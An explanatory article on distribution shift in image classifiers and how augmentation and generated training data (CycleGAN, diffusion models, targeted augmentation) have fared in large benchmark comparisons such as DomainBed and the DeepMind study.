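# Generated data and domain augmentation for robustness to distribution shift, and how well they have been tested

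## Distribution shift and the idea of widening the training set

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the inputs it receives in use. A model that does well on data like its training data (in-distribution data) often does much worse on out-of-distribution data, such as data from a new hospital, images from a camera in a new place, or drawings instead of photographs. One remedy is to widen the training set by transforming existing examples or adding examples made by a generative model.

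Image classifiers show this failure clearly. ImageNet has 1.3 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes, and its annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 renditions of 200 of these classes in forms that ImageNet leaves out, such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. They tested ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, and it misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary photographs of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

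Some notation shows why training gives no protection here. Let x be an input, y its label, f a classifier, and L(f(x), y) a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. If pairs (x, y) come from a distribution p, the risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh pair:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Nobody knows p, so nobody can compute the risk. Training minimizes the average loss over n examples instead:

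R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), or standard training. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, the average approaches the risk with enough examples, provided that training and test data share one distribution. If the model will be used on data from a different distribution q, the average still approaches the risk under the training distribution p, and the procedure does not use q. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for a given input stays the same (a cartoon lighthouse is still a lighthouse). In semantic shift, the relation between input and label changes, for instance because new classes appear. Widening the training set mostly helps with covariate shift.

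### Three shifts on a set of coloured shapes

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes data by attributes, such as an object's shape and colour, and distinguishes three ways in which a training set can misrepresent its target. Suppose the task is to name the shape, colour is irrelevant, and in the target every shape comes in every colour equally often. The table gives three possible training sets of 900 images, with invented counts.

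| Training set | Ellipses (red / green / blue) | Hearts (red / green / blue) | Squares (red / green / blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0 / 0 / 300 | 300 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 300 / 0 |
| Low-data drift | 4 / 148 / 148 | 4 / 148 / 148 | 4 / 148 / 148 |
| Unseen data shift | 0 / 150 / 150 | 0 / 150 / 150 | 0 / 150 / 150 |

Under the spurious correlation, a classifier that uses only colour ("red means heart") makes no training errors, but on the target it is right one time in three. Standard training cannot distinguish this rule from the correct one, since both have zero loss on all 900 images. Colour here is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not under shift. In a natural example from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), people photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises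 on land, so the background predicts the animal.

When red is rare, a classifier that gets every red image wrong and all others right misclassifies 12 of the 900 training images, which lowers its training accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. But its accuracy on the target is 67%, because a third of the images there are red. Face datasets with few people of some ethnic groups have this problem. When red is absent from training, the hope is that seeing both green and blue images teaches the model to ignore colour. For this reason, Wiles and colleagues require at least two values of the attribute in training.

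The three cases need different remedies. For rare colours, drawing the twelve red images more often during training may be enough. This reweighting can't fill an empty cell. The spurious set has every colour and every shape, so a program that recolours existing images could fill its empty cells. In the last set, red has to come from outside, either from a designer who knows that things can be red or from other data. Much of the dispute about generated data is about this last case.

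### Domains, and what training may draw on

A domain is a group of data that share a source or condition, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats each domain d as a distribution P(d) and the training data as a weighted mixture of these distributions. In domain generalization, the target domains have weight zero in training, so the model learns from one or several domains and must do well on another it has no data from. This is the same unseen data shift as before, with the hospital or camera in place of the colour.

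Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalization because the model can train on unlabelled examples from the target domain, or a few labelled ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, define generalization strictly as allowing no target examples, labelled or not. A laboratory with a thousand unlabelled slides from the new hospital faces an adaptation problem, because the slides show how that hospital stains its tissue. If the laboratory has to finish the model before anyone knows which hospital will buy it, it faces a generalization problem.

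Comparisons sometimes mix up the two tasks, so a fair table marks which methods had access to target data. Wang and colleagues marked this when they tested AlexNet, an older image network, on sketches of the ImageNet classes. Standard training reached 12.0% accuracy, and an adaptation method with access to unlabelled sketches reached 13.6%. Their own method, which penalizes reliance on small local patches of an image, reached 13.1% without any sketches and 14.9% with extra data augmentation. All four accuracies are low, but augmentation added 1.8 points here, slightly more than the 1.6 points the adaptation method gained over standard training.

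Choosing a model's settings by its score on the target domain also leaks information about that domain into the model. Koh and colleagues avoid this by choosing settings on domains used for neither training nor testing.

### How generative models make new examples

A generative model approximates the distribution of its own training data, called its upstream data, and can produce new samples from that approximation. A conditional model approximates p(x | c), the distribution of images x given a condition c, such as a class label or a line of text. Most experiments with generated images use one of two families of generative model.

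A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between adjusting D to separate real images from generated ones and adjusting G to make D fail. D maximizes and G minimizes E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where x is a real image. With perfect optimization, the generated distribution would equal the real one, and D could do no better than always answer 1/2. In practice, generators often miss the rarer kinds of image, and augmentation is often meant to supply those. Generating an image takes one random z and one pass through G. For generating images of a chosen class, both networks also receive the class label, so D can reject a realistic image of the wrong class. A related design, CycleGAN, takes an existing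 image instead of z and redraws it in the style of another domain. It learns from a collection of images from each domain, and the images don't need to be paired.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image x and mixes it with random noise ε to a chosen degree t:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 (almost the clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). A network receives xₜ, t and the condition c, and training minimizes the squared difference between its estimate of the noise and the true ε. Sampling starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the estimated noise at each of tens or hundreds of steps until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind many of the experiments, works on a compressed code of the image, which it decodes at the end, and takes text as its condition. For example, Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving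 Reality to Imagination*, put class names into 80 templates such as "a photo of a dog" and passed the captions through a text encoder. Sampling can also start from a noised version of a real photograph, which yields variations on it. A guidance setting controls how strongly the condition influences sampling. Stronger guidance gives images that fit the text better but resemble one another more.

In both families, the label of a new image is whatever the user asked for, and nobody knows whether the image matches it until someone checks.

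### Two conditions on an added example

An added example can help against a shift only if its label remains correct and it covers variation present in the target data but missing from the training set. Wiles and colleagues make a similar point, writing that how well an augmentation works depends on how closely it approximates the true process by which attributes give rise to images.

The conditions conflict, because larger changes add more to the training set but are more likely to make the label wrong. Shifting a photograph by two pixels keeps the label correct but adds almost nothing. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and recolouring a lemon green can make it look like a lime. Whether a change is safe also depends on the task. Recolouring an object, for example, is harmless if the label is its shape but makes the label wrong if the label is its colour.

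Making the training set larger does not guarantee either condition. A generator trained on the first training set in the table, with its 300 blue ellipses, 300 red hearts and 300 green squares, has seen only red hearts, so it draws red hearts. If it adds 8,100 images, making the set ten times as large, and one in ten has the requested class's colour but the wrong shape, then 7,290 of the new images repeat pairings already in the set and 810 carry a wrong label. The rule that looks only at colour still fits all 9,000 labels and still scores 33% on the target. The correct rule, which looks at shape, now disagrees with 810 labels, a training error of 9%. Both rules fit the original labels equally well, so standard training had no basis for choosing between them, but the colour rule fits the enlarged set better.

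Something like the harmless half of this example has happened with real images. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with about ten times as many labelled images. Its error fell from 7.9% to 7.0% on photographs, and only from 63.9% to 62.8% on renditions. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures could help more, which they attributed to the renditions people post there. That explanation is plausible, but the Instagram collection was also a hundred times larger.

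CLIP took widening about as far as it could go in 2021, learning to match images with captions from 400 million examples on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) found that CLIP reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven naturally shifted test sets by up to 75%. Yet CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels did. A search of its training data found almost no similar images. The paper calls it naive to assume that a large and varied enough training set makes all data in-distribution.

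### The datasets on which the experiments rest

A small number of datasets recur throughout this literature.

- PACS, from Li and colleagues, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- DomainNet, which Peng, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, introduced, has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six domains, from photographs and clipart to quick drawings by players of an online game.
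- Camelyon17, in the version of Koh and colleagues, has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour.
- iWildCam, also in their version, has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, with 182 animal species as labels.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
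- ImageNet-R is the set of 30,000 renditions from Hendrycks and colleagues.
- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of objects with randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, in 313 classes of which ImageNet shares 113, according to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020).

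The four ImageNet test sets date from 2019 and 2020 but remain in use; *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) evaluates on Sketch, R and V2.

Models trained in the standard way lose accuracy on all of them, but by very different amounts. On Camelyon17, accuracy falls from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on a new one. On iWildCam, the macro F1 score, which counts rare species as much as common ones, falls from 47.0 to 31.0 on new cameras. AlexNet gets 56.5% on the original ImageNet photographs, 44.0% on V2 and about 12% on Sketch.

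Part of such a gap can have causes other than the shift, such as the new data being harder. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, and a later analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, shrank the V2 drop from 11–14% to 3.6% by correcting for a bias in how the images were selected. Recht and colleagues also found a linear relationship between models' accuracy on the old photographs and their accuracy on the new ones, and later work measures effective robustness as a model's height above such a line. To check whether the target domains were harder in themselves, Koh and colleagues also trained models on a mixture that included those domains, where they had enough data. These models did well on both the original and target domains, so those targets were not inherently harder. The Camelyon17 figures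 above lack this control. They also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points on the new hospital, so a three-point gain there over a few runs is weak evidence that a method helps.

The PACS results should be interpreted with similar care. Li and colleagues took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on three domains and tested it on the fourth. It reached 54.1% on sketches and 87.7% on photographs. But ImageNet consists of photographs, so the photograph domain was unseen only in the sense that it was left out of the further training.

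## Two large comparisons of robustness methods that disagreed

By 2020 there were dozens of training algorithms for domain generalization, and most of the papers introducing them reported better results than standard training. These results were hard to compare because the papers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed and reran eight of the algorithms on it. None clearly beat standard training. In 2021, Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind found that pretraining and augmentation, including augmentation by a learned generator, gave large gains over standard training in many cases. The two studies disagree less than these results suggest, because standard training in DomainBed already included much of what Wiles and colleagues counted as an improvement on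 it.

### How DomainBed compared the algorithms

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) expanded the comparison, under the same title, to 14 algorithms and 58,000 trained models. They used PACS, DomainNet and five other datasets: VLCS (photographs from four collections), Office-Home (household objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (animals photographed by four wildlife cameras), and two sets of handwritten digits, one rotated and one coloured. They hid each domain of a dataset in turn, trained on the remaining domains and tested on the hidden one.

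Most of the algorithms change what the network learns and leave the images unchanged. CORAL, for example, pushes the network's internal features to have the same mean and covariance in every training domain. DANN trains an adversary to guess the domain from the features, and trains the network to make the adversary fail. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains the network to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Mixup is the closest to domain augmentation because it blends images from different domains, along with their labels. None of the 14 algorithms uses a generative model to make new images.

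Every algorithm got the same tuning budget of 20 random settings per hidden domain. The whole study ran three times with new random choices, including new settings, so the reported errors include luck in the search. Except on the digits, every algorithm, including standard training, started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained with random crops, flips, colour jitter and occasional greyscale.

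### Why the selection rule changes the ranking

Researchers have to pick one model after 20 training runs, but in domain generalization they have no validation set from the target domain to guide the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that some earlier papers did not describe how they chose their settings, so readers can't tell whether those papers used test data. They compared three rules for selecting a model.

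- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain, pools the held-back parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and scores each on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average then get a final run on all the training domains. This assumes that training and target domains come from one population of domains.
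- Test-domain validation, or the oracle, picks the model by its accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. Only the last checkpoint of each run counts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it shows how much better selection could gain.

The table gives accuracy in percent under the three rules, in the order training-domain / leave-one-domain-out / oracle.

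| Algorithm | Coloured digits | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.5 / 36.7 / 57.8 | 66.6 / 63.2 / 68.7 |
| IRM | 52.0 / 40.3 / 67.7 | 65.4 / 62.0 / 66.9 |
| Mixup | 52.1 / 33.4 / 58.4 | 66.7 / 63.8 / 69.0 |
| CORAL | 51.5 / 39.7 / 58.6 | 67.5 / 65.0 / 69.2 |

On the coloured digits, IRM leads standard training by half a point under training-domain validation and by 9.9 points under the oracle. Colour predicts the label in all three domains, but in one of them the relation is reversed. When that domain is the target, a classifier that relies on colour scores best in validation on the training domains and worst on the target. Training-domain validation therefore tends not to select the settings at which IRM ignores colour.

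This doesn't show in the average over datasets. On average, IRM is 1.8 points behind standard training even with the oracle, largely because it scores 28.0% on DomainNet, where standard training scores 41.3%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat standard training by more than one point, but in their own table CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation. They also report that no improvement was statistically significant, which is a safer claim, although three repetitions could easily miss a real gain of a point. The scores are close partly because many of the algorithms add a penalty to standard training and become equivalent to it when the penalty's weight is near zero. Some results were also unstable, such as those for MMD, an algorithm that matches feature distributions. It averaged 66.8% in the 2020 version of the paper and 63.3% in the 2021 version.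 About two thirds of the drop came from DomainNet, where MMD's standard error in the later version was 9.5 points.

They also tested components of their standard training separately. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised average accuracy on the five photographic and artistic datasets from 62.8% to 66.6%. Removing augmentation from the ResNet-50 lowered the average by only 0.6 points, but the average again combines opposite effects. Augmentation raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the wildlife cameras and 2.3 on PACS, and lowered it by about a point on VLCS and on Office-Home. The test probably understates the effect of augmentation, because the ImageNet pretraining had already used it.

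### A model of shift in which a generator can help

Wiles and colleagues started from a model of where shift comes from. Each image x has attributes y¹, …, yᴷ, such as shape, colour or hospital, and one of them is the label. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what images with that combination look like. In this model, shift changes only the first factor. For example, red hearts may be common in training and rare in the target, but they look the same in both. This assumption fails if a hospital replaces its scanner, unless the scanner is one of the attributes.

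Under this assumption there are two ways to correct the training set. Resampling draws each training image with a weight W = p(y) / p_train(y), where y stands for the whole combination of attributes, p(y) is its frequency in the target and p_train(y) its frequency in training. Call the result p_reweight. The other way is to learn an approximation p̂(x | y) of the second factor and draw new images from it in the proportions of the target. The augmented distribution mixes the two:

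p_aug = (1 − α) · p_reweight + α · p̂(x | y) · p(y)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of generated images. With a perfect generator, the second term would equal the target distribution, and a classifier could train on the target without anyone collecting images from it. But p̂ has to be learned from the training set, so everything it can generate also derives from that set.

### How CycleGAN translates an image

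For p̂, Wiles and colleagues used a translator that gives an existing image a new attribute value. For example, such a translator might turn red shapes into blue ones and back. The design goes back to CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*.

1. Someone sorts the images into a red collection X and a blue collection Y. Every image therefore needs a colour label.
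2. A generator G turns red images into blue ones, while a discriminator D_Y learns to tell its outputs from real blue images. G trains to make D_Y fail.
3. A generator F and a discriminator D_X do the same in the other direction.
4. Each image also makes a round trip. A red image x goes through G and then F, and training penalizes the difference between F(G(x)) and x. Blue images make the trip in the opposite order.

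The penalty in the last step is the cycle-consistency loss, which adds up absolute differences between pixels:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

In this formula y is an image from the blue collection. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and λ · L_cyc, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10. With the adversarial losses alone, a generator could turn each red image into an arbitrary blue one, because those losses only compare whole collections. In practice it may also turn every input into the same image. The round trip forces G to preserve enough of the original for F to restore it.

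However, cycle consistency does not guarantee that a translated image still matches its label. If G turns every red heart into a blue ellipse and F turns every blue ellipse into a red heart, the round trip recovers the original image even though the translated image has the wrong label. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) reduced this risk by training translators within one class. One of its cases was skin cancer, where coloured bandages appear on some benign lesions and classifiers learn to associate the bandages with benign lesions. The translators learn the difference between subgroups of the same class, so each image needs a subgroup label as well as a class label. Replacing the translator with hand-designed augmentation widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups by 3.35 percentage points.

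Goel and colleagues combined translation with a new training objective that protects the worst subgroup. Wiles and colleagues left that objective out to test the translated images alone. Because they had more than two attribute values, they trained a StarGAN, a single generator that takes an image and the attribute value its output should have, although they label the method CycleGAN in their charts. For each training image they picked a value at random, translated the image and kept its label. They trained the classifier only on translated images, which means α = 1 in the formula (they wrote α = 0 in one appendix, apparently by mistake).

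### The formula on coloured shapes

Suppose the spurious training set from the previous section, with 300 blue ellipses, 300 red hearts and 300 green squares, also had one image of each of the six missing combinations. All nine combinations are equally common in the target.

With α = 0, the method only resamples. A red heart has weight (1/9) / (300/906), or about 0.34, and the one blue heart has weight (1/9) / (1/906), or about 101. In 900 draws each combination comes up about 100 times, so colour no longer predicts shape. But the blue hearts are all the same picture, and a network can memorize its size and position instead of learning what a heart is.

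With α = 1, every image comes from the translator. Of 900 translated images, about 300 started as hearts, and about 100 of these end up blue, giving up to 100 different blue hearts with the varied sizes and positions of the red hearts they came from. With α = 0.5, there would be about 50 copies of the one real blue heart and about 50 translated blue hearts.

This works only if the translator changes only the colour, which is difficult to learn from a training set where nearly all the blue images are ellipses. The discriminator can reject a correct blue heart for its shape alone, which pushes the generator towards ellipses. The reconstruction loss pushes it to keep the heart. Which effect is stronger depends on the weight of the adversarial loss, for which Wiles and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 10. About 600 of the 900 images get a new colour, and if one in ten of those also changed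 shape, 60 labels would be wrong.

### What 85,000 models showed

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models. Four of their six datasets are controlled: dSprites (the coloured shapes), Shapes3D (solids in a synthetic room), MPI3D (real images of objects on a robotic arm) and SmallNORB (toys under different lighting and camera angles). The other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The researchers created each shift by choosing which images to train on. For the spurious correlation on Camelyon17, the images from each hospital either all showed tumour or all showed none, apart from a small number N of exceptions.

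Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN augmentation was consistently the best method. ImageNet augmentation (random crops and colour jitter) and pretraining on ImageNet also helped consistently. Under low-data drift, where some attribute values are rare, pretraining ranked first and CycleGAN gave a smaller improvement. With unseen attribute values, pretraining and ImageNet augmentation had the best typical ranks, and CycleGAN and DANN also did well.

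No method was best on every dataset, and the exceptions were on the real data. With unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, hand-designed augmentation or DANN beat pretraining. With unseen cameras in iWildCam, the best models were a vision transformer and a plain four-layer network, neither designed to handle shift. This result is hard to compare with Koh and colleagues' result because Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy rather than macro F1.

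The effect of hand-designed augmentation depended even more on the dataset. Colour jitter was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where shape is the label and colour varies, but it hurt performance on Camelyon17. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. This fits the view of Wiles and colleagues that an augmentation has to match real variation in the data. They suggest that a poor match makes the network use capacity on an irrelevant invariance, but admit that choosing augmentations without trying them all remains an open problem.

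The results also depended on the choice of label. On dSprites, all methods scored almost perfectly when colour was the label and some shapes were withheld, but not when shape was the label and a colour was withheld. The size of the training set changed the ranking of the methods too. With less data, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

### Why a translator helps less with unseen values

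Under spurious correlation, the translator only has to recombine colours and shapes from its training data. Its discriminator is trained on hundreds of blue images, so it can guide the generator to produce blue. Under low-data drift, the discriminator may be trained on only ten blue images.

If the training set has no blue images, the discriminator has nothing to compare a blue output with. The generator's input has a slot for each attribute value, but no training example uses the one for blue. The translator can still translate between red and green, and a classifier trained on the results may learn to ignore colour. Whether this extends to blue images depends on how the classifier generalises.

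The datasets differ in how much variation is missing from the training set. The Shapes3D training set had two of the ten object colours, and the SmallNORB training set had four of the 18 camera angles. Pretraining has an advantage here because ImageNet contains many colours and angles, which supply the missing variation. This also raises the problem of leakage, since a pretrained network may already have been trained on images from the supposedly unseen domain.

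Wiles and colleagues did find gains from CycleGAN on unseen values. The three training hospitals already stain tissue differently, so recolouring one hospital's slides to match another's weakens the link between stain and diagnosis. But CycleGAN cannot reproduce a fourth hospital's stain if that stain lies outside the range of the first three.

### How far the verdicts conflict

The two studies meant different things by "standard training". In DomainBed, it included ImageNet pretraining and augmentation on every dataset except the digit datasets. Wiles and colleagues used a resampled ResNet without pretraining or augmentation as their baseline, and counted both as methods that improve on it. DomainBed's finding that nothing clearly beats a pretrained, augmented network is therefore consistent with Wiles and colleagues' finding that such networks beat plain ones.

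The two studies mostly agree on the methods they both tested. These include IRM, CORAL, DANN, Mixup and SagNet, which is designed to make the network ignore style. Wiles and colleagues concluded that such algorithms offer limited improvement and are rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation. Only the success of CycleGAN cannot be checked against DomainBed, which tested no learned translator. Only one of DomainBed's datasets, the coloured digits, was built around a spurious correlation, and it makes up a seventh of the average.

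The two comparisons also combine results differently. DomainBed averages accuracies. For spurious correlation and low-data drift, Wiles and colleagues averaged percentage changes over the baseline. A rise from 20% to 30% therefore counts as 50%, and a rise from 80% to 90% as 12.5%, so datasets on which the baseline does badly dominate the average. For unseen values, they compared ranks, so a method that wins by a tenth of a point gets the same rank as one that wins by ten points.

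Model selection probably matters less for the conflict, except under spurious correlation. Wiles and colleagues mostly chose models on data from the training distribution, but for unseen hospitals and cameras they used the out-of-distribution validation sets of Koh and colleagues. When they switched to in-distribution validation there, the methods kept a similar order. For spurious correlation they used in-distribution validation, which the coloured digits show can hide what IRM can do. A translator such as CycleGAN depends less on the choice of settings because it removes the correlation from the training images themselves, and this may explain part of its lead over IRM.

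The tuning budgets were also unequal. Wiles and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for CycleGAN and three for hand-designed augmentation or the plain ResNet, whereas DomainBed tried 20 for every algorithm.

### What later comparisons found

Standard training has remained hard to beat in the several years since both studies. *ERM++* (2023) improved only the tuning of standard training and outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a 2026 benchmark on data such as kitchen videos and motor signals, specialized methods again gained only marginally over standard training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of training on pooled domains a persistent puzzle, but it also describes a setting where pooling is provably suboptimal and a classifier that uses domain information does better.

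Like Wiles and colleagues, other researchers separated kinds of shift. *OoD-Bench* (2021), which builds on DomainBed's code, distinguishes changes of style from changes in how features correlate with labels, and found that most algorithms do not handle both equally well. According to *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022), only a couple of methods in that benchmark beat standard training on each kind of shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 real datasets of images, text and medical records, and again found gains on some kinds of shift but not others. They also found that selecting the model with the highest validation accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well, even without attribute labels.

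Later evidence on augmentation is more favourable. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) held out each of five domains in turn and found that varying the tissue stain considerably improved the results of standard training. Colour jitter had worsened results on Camelyon17, so the kind of colour change seems to matter, though the survey limits its conclusion to the one dataset it used.

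Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest successor to the DeepMind study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, with 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. They used the same three shifts, alone and combined. Spurious correlation was the hardest, and adding another shift to it made almost no difference. They concluded that hand-designed augmentation did best overall on both controlled and real data. The averages below, in percent, only partly support this conclusion.

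| Training | Controlled datasets | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18, from scratch | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| With hand-designed augmentation, from scratch | 69.8 | 51.2 |
| Plain ResNet-18, pretrained | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| With hand-designed augmentation, pretrained | 83.7 | 68.3 |

The real datasets are iWildCam, Camelyon17 and a set of satellite images. Without pretraining, all four augmentation methods scored below the plain network on these datasets. With pretraining, the methods helped, but a plain pretrained vision transformer scored higher, at 70.9%.

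Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps against one shift tends to help against the others, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that augmentation raised accuracy even when training and test data had the same distribution, a general gain that would appear under every shift. The study covers the shift on which CycleGAN had done best, but it doesn't test that result because none of its 26 methods translates images between known attribute values.

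## Hand-designed augmentation for camera traps, tissue slides and bird calls

Wiles and colleagues left open how to choose an augmentation without trying them all. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) proposed randomizing only the features that vary between domains and are unrelated to the label. On wildlife photographs, tissue slides and bird recordings, this gave larger gains than any generic augmentation or invariance method they tried. However, it requires knowing which features to randomize.

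### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues classify the features of an input by whether they depend on the label and whether they depend on the domain. With camera traps (fixed cameras that photograph passing animals), each camera is a domain and the species is the label.

| | Depends on the label | Independent of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the domain | Object features, such as the animal's shape | Noise, such as which way the animal faces |
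| Depends on the domain | Robust domain features, such as the habitat | Spurious domain features, such as two trees or three |

Dependence here means dependence across the whole population of cameras, where the number of trees in view is independent of the species. But if the only training camera with three trees in view mostly photographs zebras, then in the training data, three trees predict a zebra.

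Write an input as x = f(x_obj, x_noise, x_rob, x_spu), and let a prime mark a feature that an augmentation replaces with a random value. The three types of augmentation are then:

- generic: f(x_obj, x′_noise, x_rob, x_spu)
- domain-invariant: f(x_obj, x_noise, x′_rob, x′_spu)
- targeted: f(x_obj, x_noise, x_rob, x′_spu)

A horizontal flip is a generic augmentation, because animals face left and right equally often at every camera. It does not stop a classifier from relying on the trees in the background. Domain-invariant augmentation does, by pasting animals onto random backgrounds, but it also removes useful information about habitat. For example, a dark flank at the edge of a night photograph could belong to an African elephant or a tapir. Kenyan savanna in the background would point to an elephant and Guatemalan forest to a tapir, but a classifier trained on random backgrounds has learned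 to ignore this clue. It would be better at recognizing an elephant in Guatemala, but wild elephants don't live there.

Tissue slides have a similar problem. In Camelyon17, most patients at two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer. Cancer stage affects how tumours look, so making slides from the three hospitals indistinguishable could erase information about the tumours along with the differences in stain.

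### How many training domains a linear model needs

Gao and colleagues analysed the three types in a linear regression. Each domain has robust attributes μ_rob and spurious attributes μ_spu, all independent and normally distributed with variance τ². An example's domain features equal these attributes plus noise of variance σ². The label is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_rob · μ_rob + noise

so the spurious attributes have no effect on it. Let p_rob be the number of robust attributes, p_dom the number of robust and spurious attributes together, and γ² = τ²/σ², which they assume is above 1. The training set has D domains with infinitely many examples each. The quantity of interest is the excess risk, meaning the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. With K = τ²γ²‖β_rob‖² / (1 + γ²), they proved the following:

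- With standard training or generic augmentation, the excess risk is at least K(1 − D/p_dom) whenever D is below p_dom.
- With domain-invariant augmentation it is exactly K, however many domains there are.
- With targeted augmentation it shrinks in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large enough relative to p_rob.

The reason is that when there are few domains, the model can use spurious attributes to identify each one. For example, three trees in the background identify one camera, which stands in the savanna. Adding more cameras breaks this link, but adding more photographs from the same cameras does not. Targeted augmentation breaks it directly, so the number of domains needed depends on p_rob instead of the much larger p_dom.

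Gao and colleagues' simulations used 5 robust attributes, 500 spurious attributes and γ² = 10. If D is 243, the number of training cameras in iWildCam, the formulas give an excess risk of at least 0.52K for standard training and at most about 0.035K for targeted augmentation. With these values, their theorem comparing the two methods guarantees an advantage for targeted augmentation only when D is between 240 and 311, but the simulations also showed an advantage well outside that range.

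The theory applies less well to the other two datasets. Even with a single robust attribute, the upper bound for targeted augmentation requires at least 29 training domains, but Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals and the bird dataset has nine microphones. The proofs also assume that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, and that the augmentation randomizes every spurious attribute without changing any robust one. The assumption of infinite data also matters. When the simulation had only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation did reduce the error, and domain-invariant augmentation beat standard training when there were few domains.

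### Pasting animals, varying dyes and moving bird calls

For iWildCam, the augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a training camera that has recorded the same species. This changes the trees and lighting but keeps the habitat roughly the same. About 48,000 of the 130,000 training photographs show no animal, so there are plenty of backgrounds. The dataset includes outlines of the animals, which its makers produced with a detector and a segmentation model.

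For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues used stain colour jitter, which pathology researchers had introduced in 2018. Laboratories dye tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns their surroundings pink. The amount of dye varies between hospitals. Each dye absorbs a fraction of the light, so taking logarithms turns the combined effect into a sum that a program can separate:

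1. For a pixel x, compute S = −log(x + ε) M⁻¹, where M is a fixed matrix of dye colours and ε a tiny constant. S estimates the amount of each dye (the matrix also has a third dye).
2. Replace S with αS + β, where α is a random number near 1 and β a random number near 0. Gao and colleagues tuned the largest deviation within the range from 0.05 to 0.1.
3. Convert back to colours with exp(−(αS + β)M) − ε.

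The cells keep their shapes, and only the apparent staining changes.

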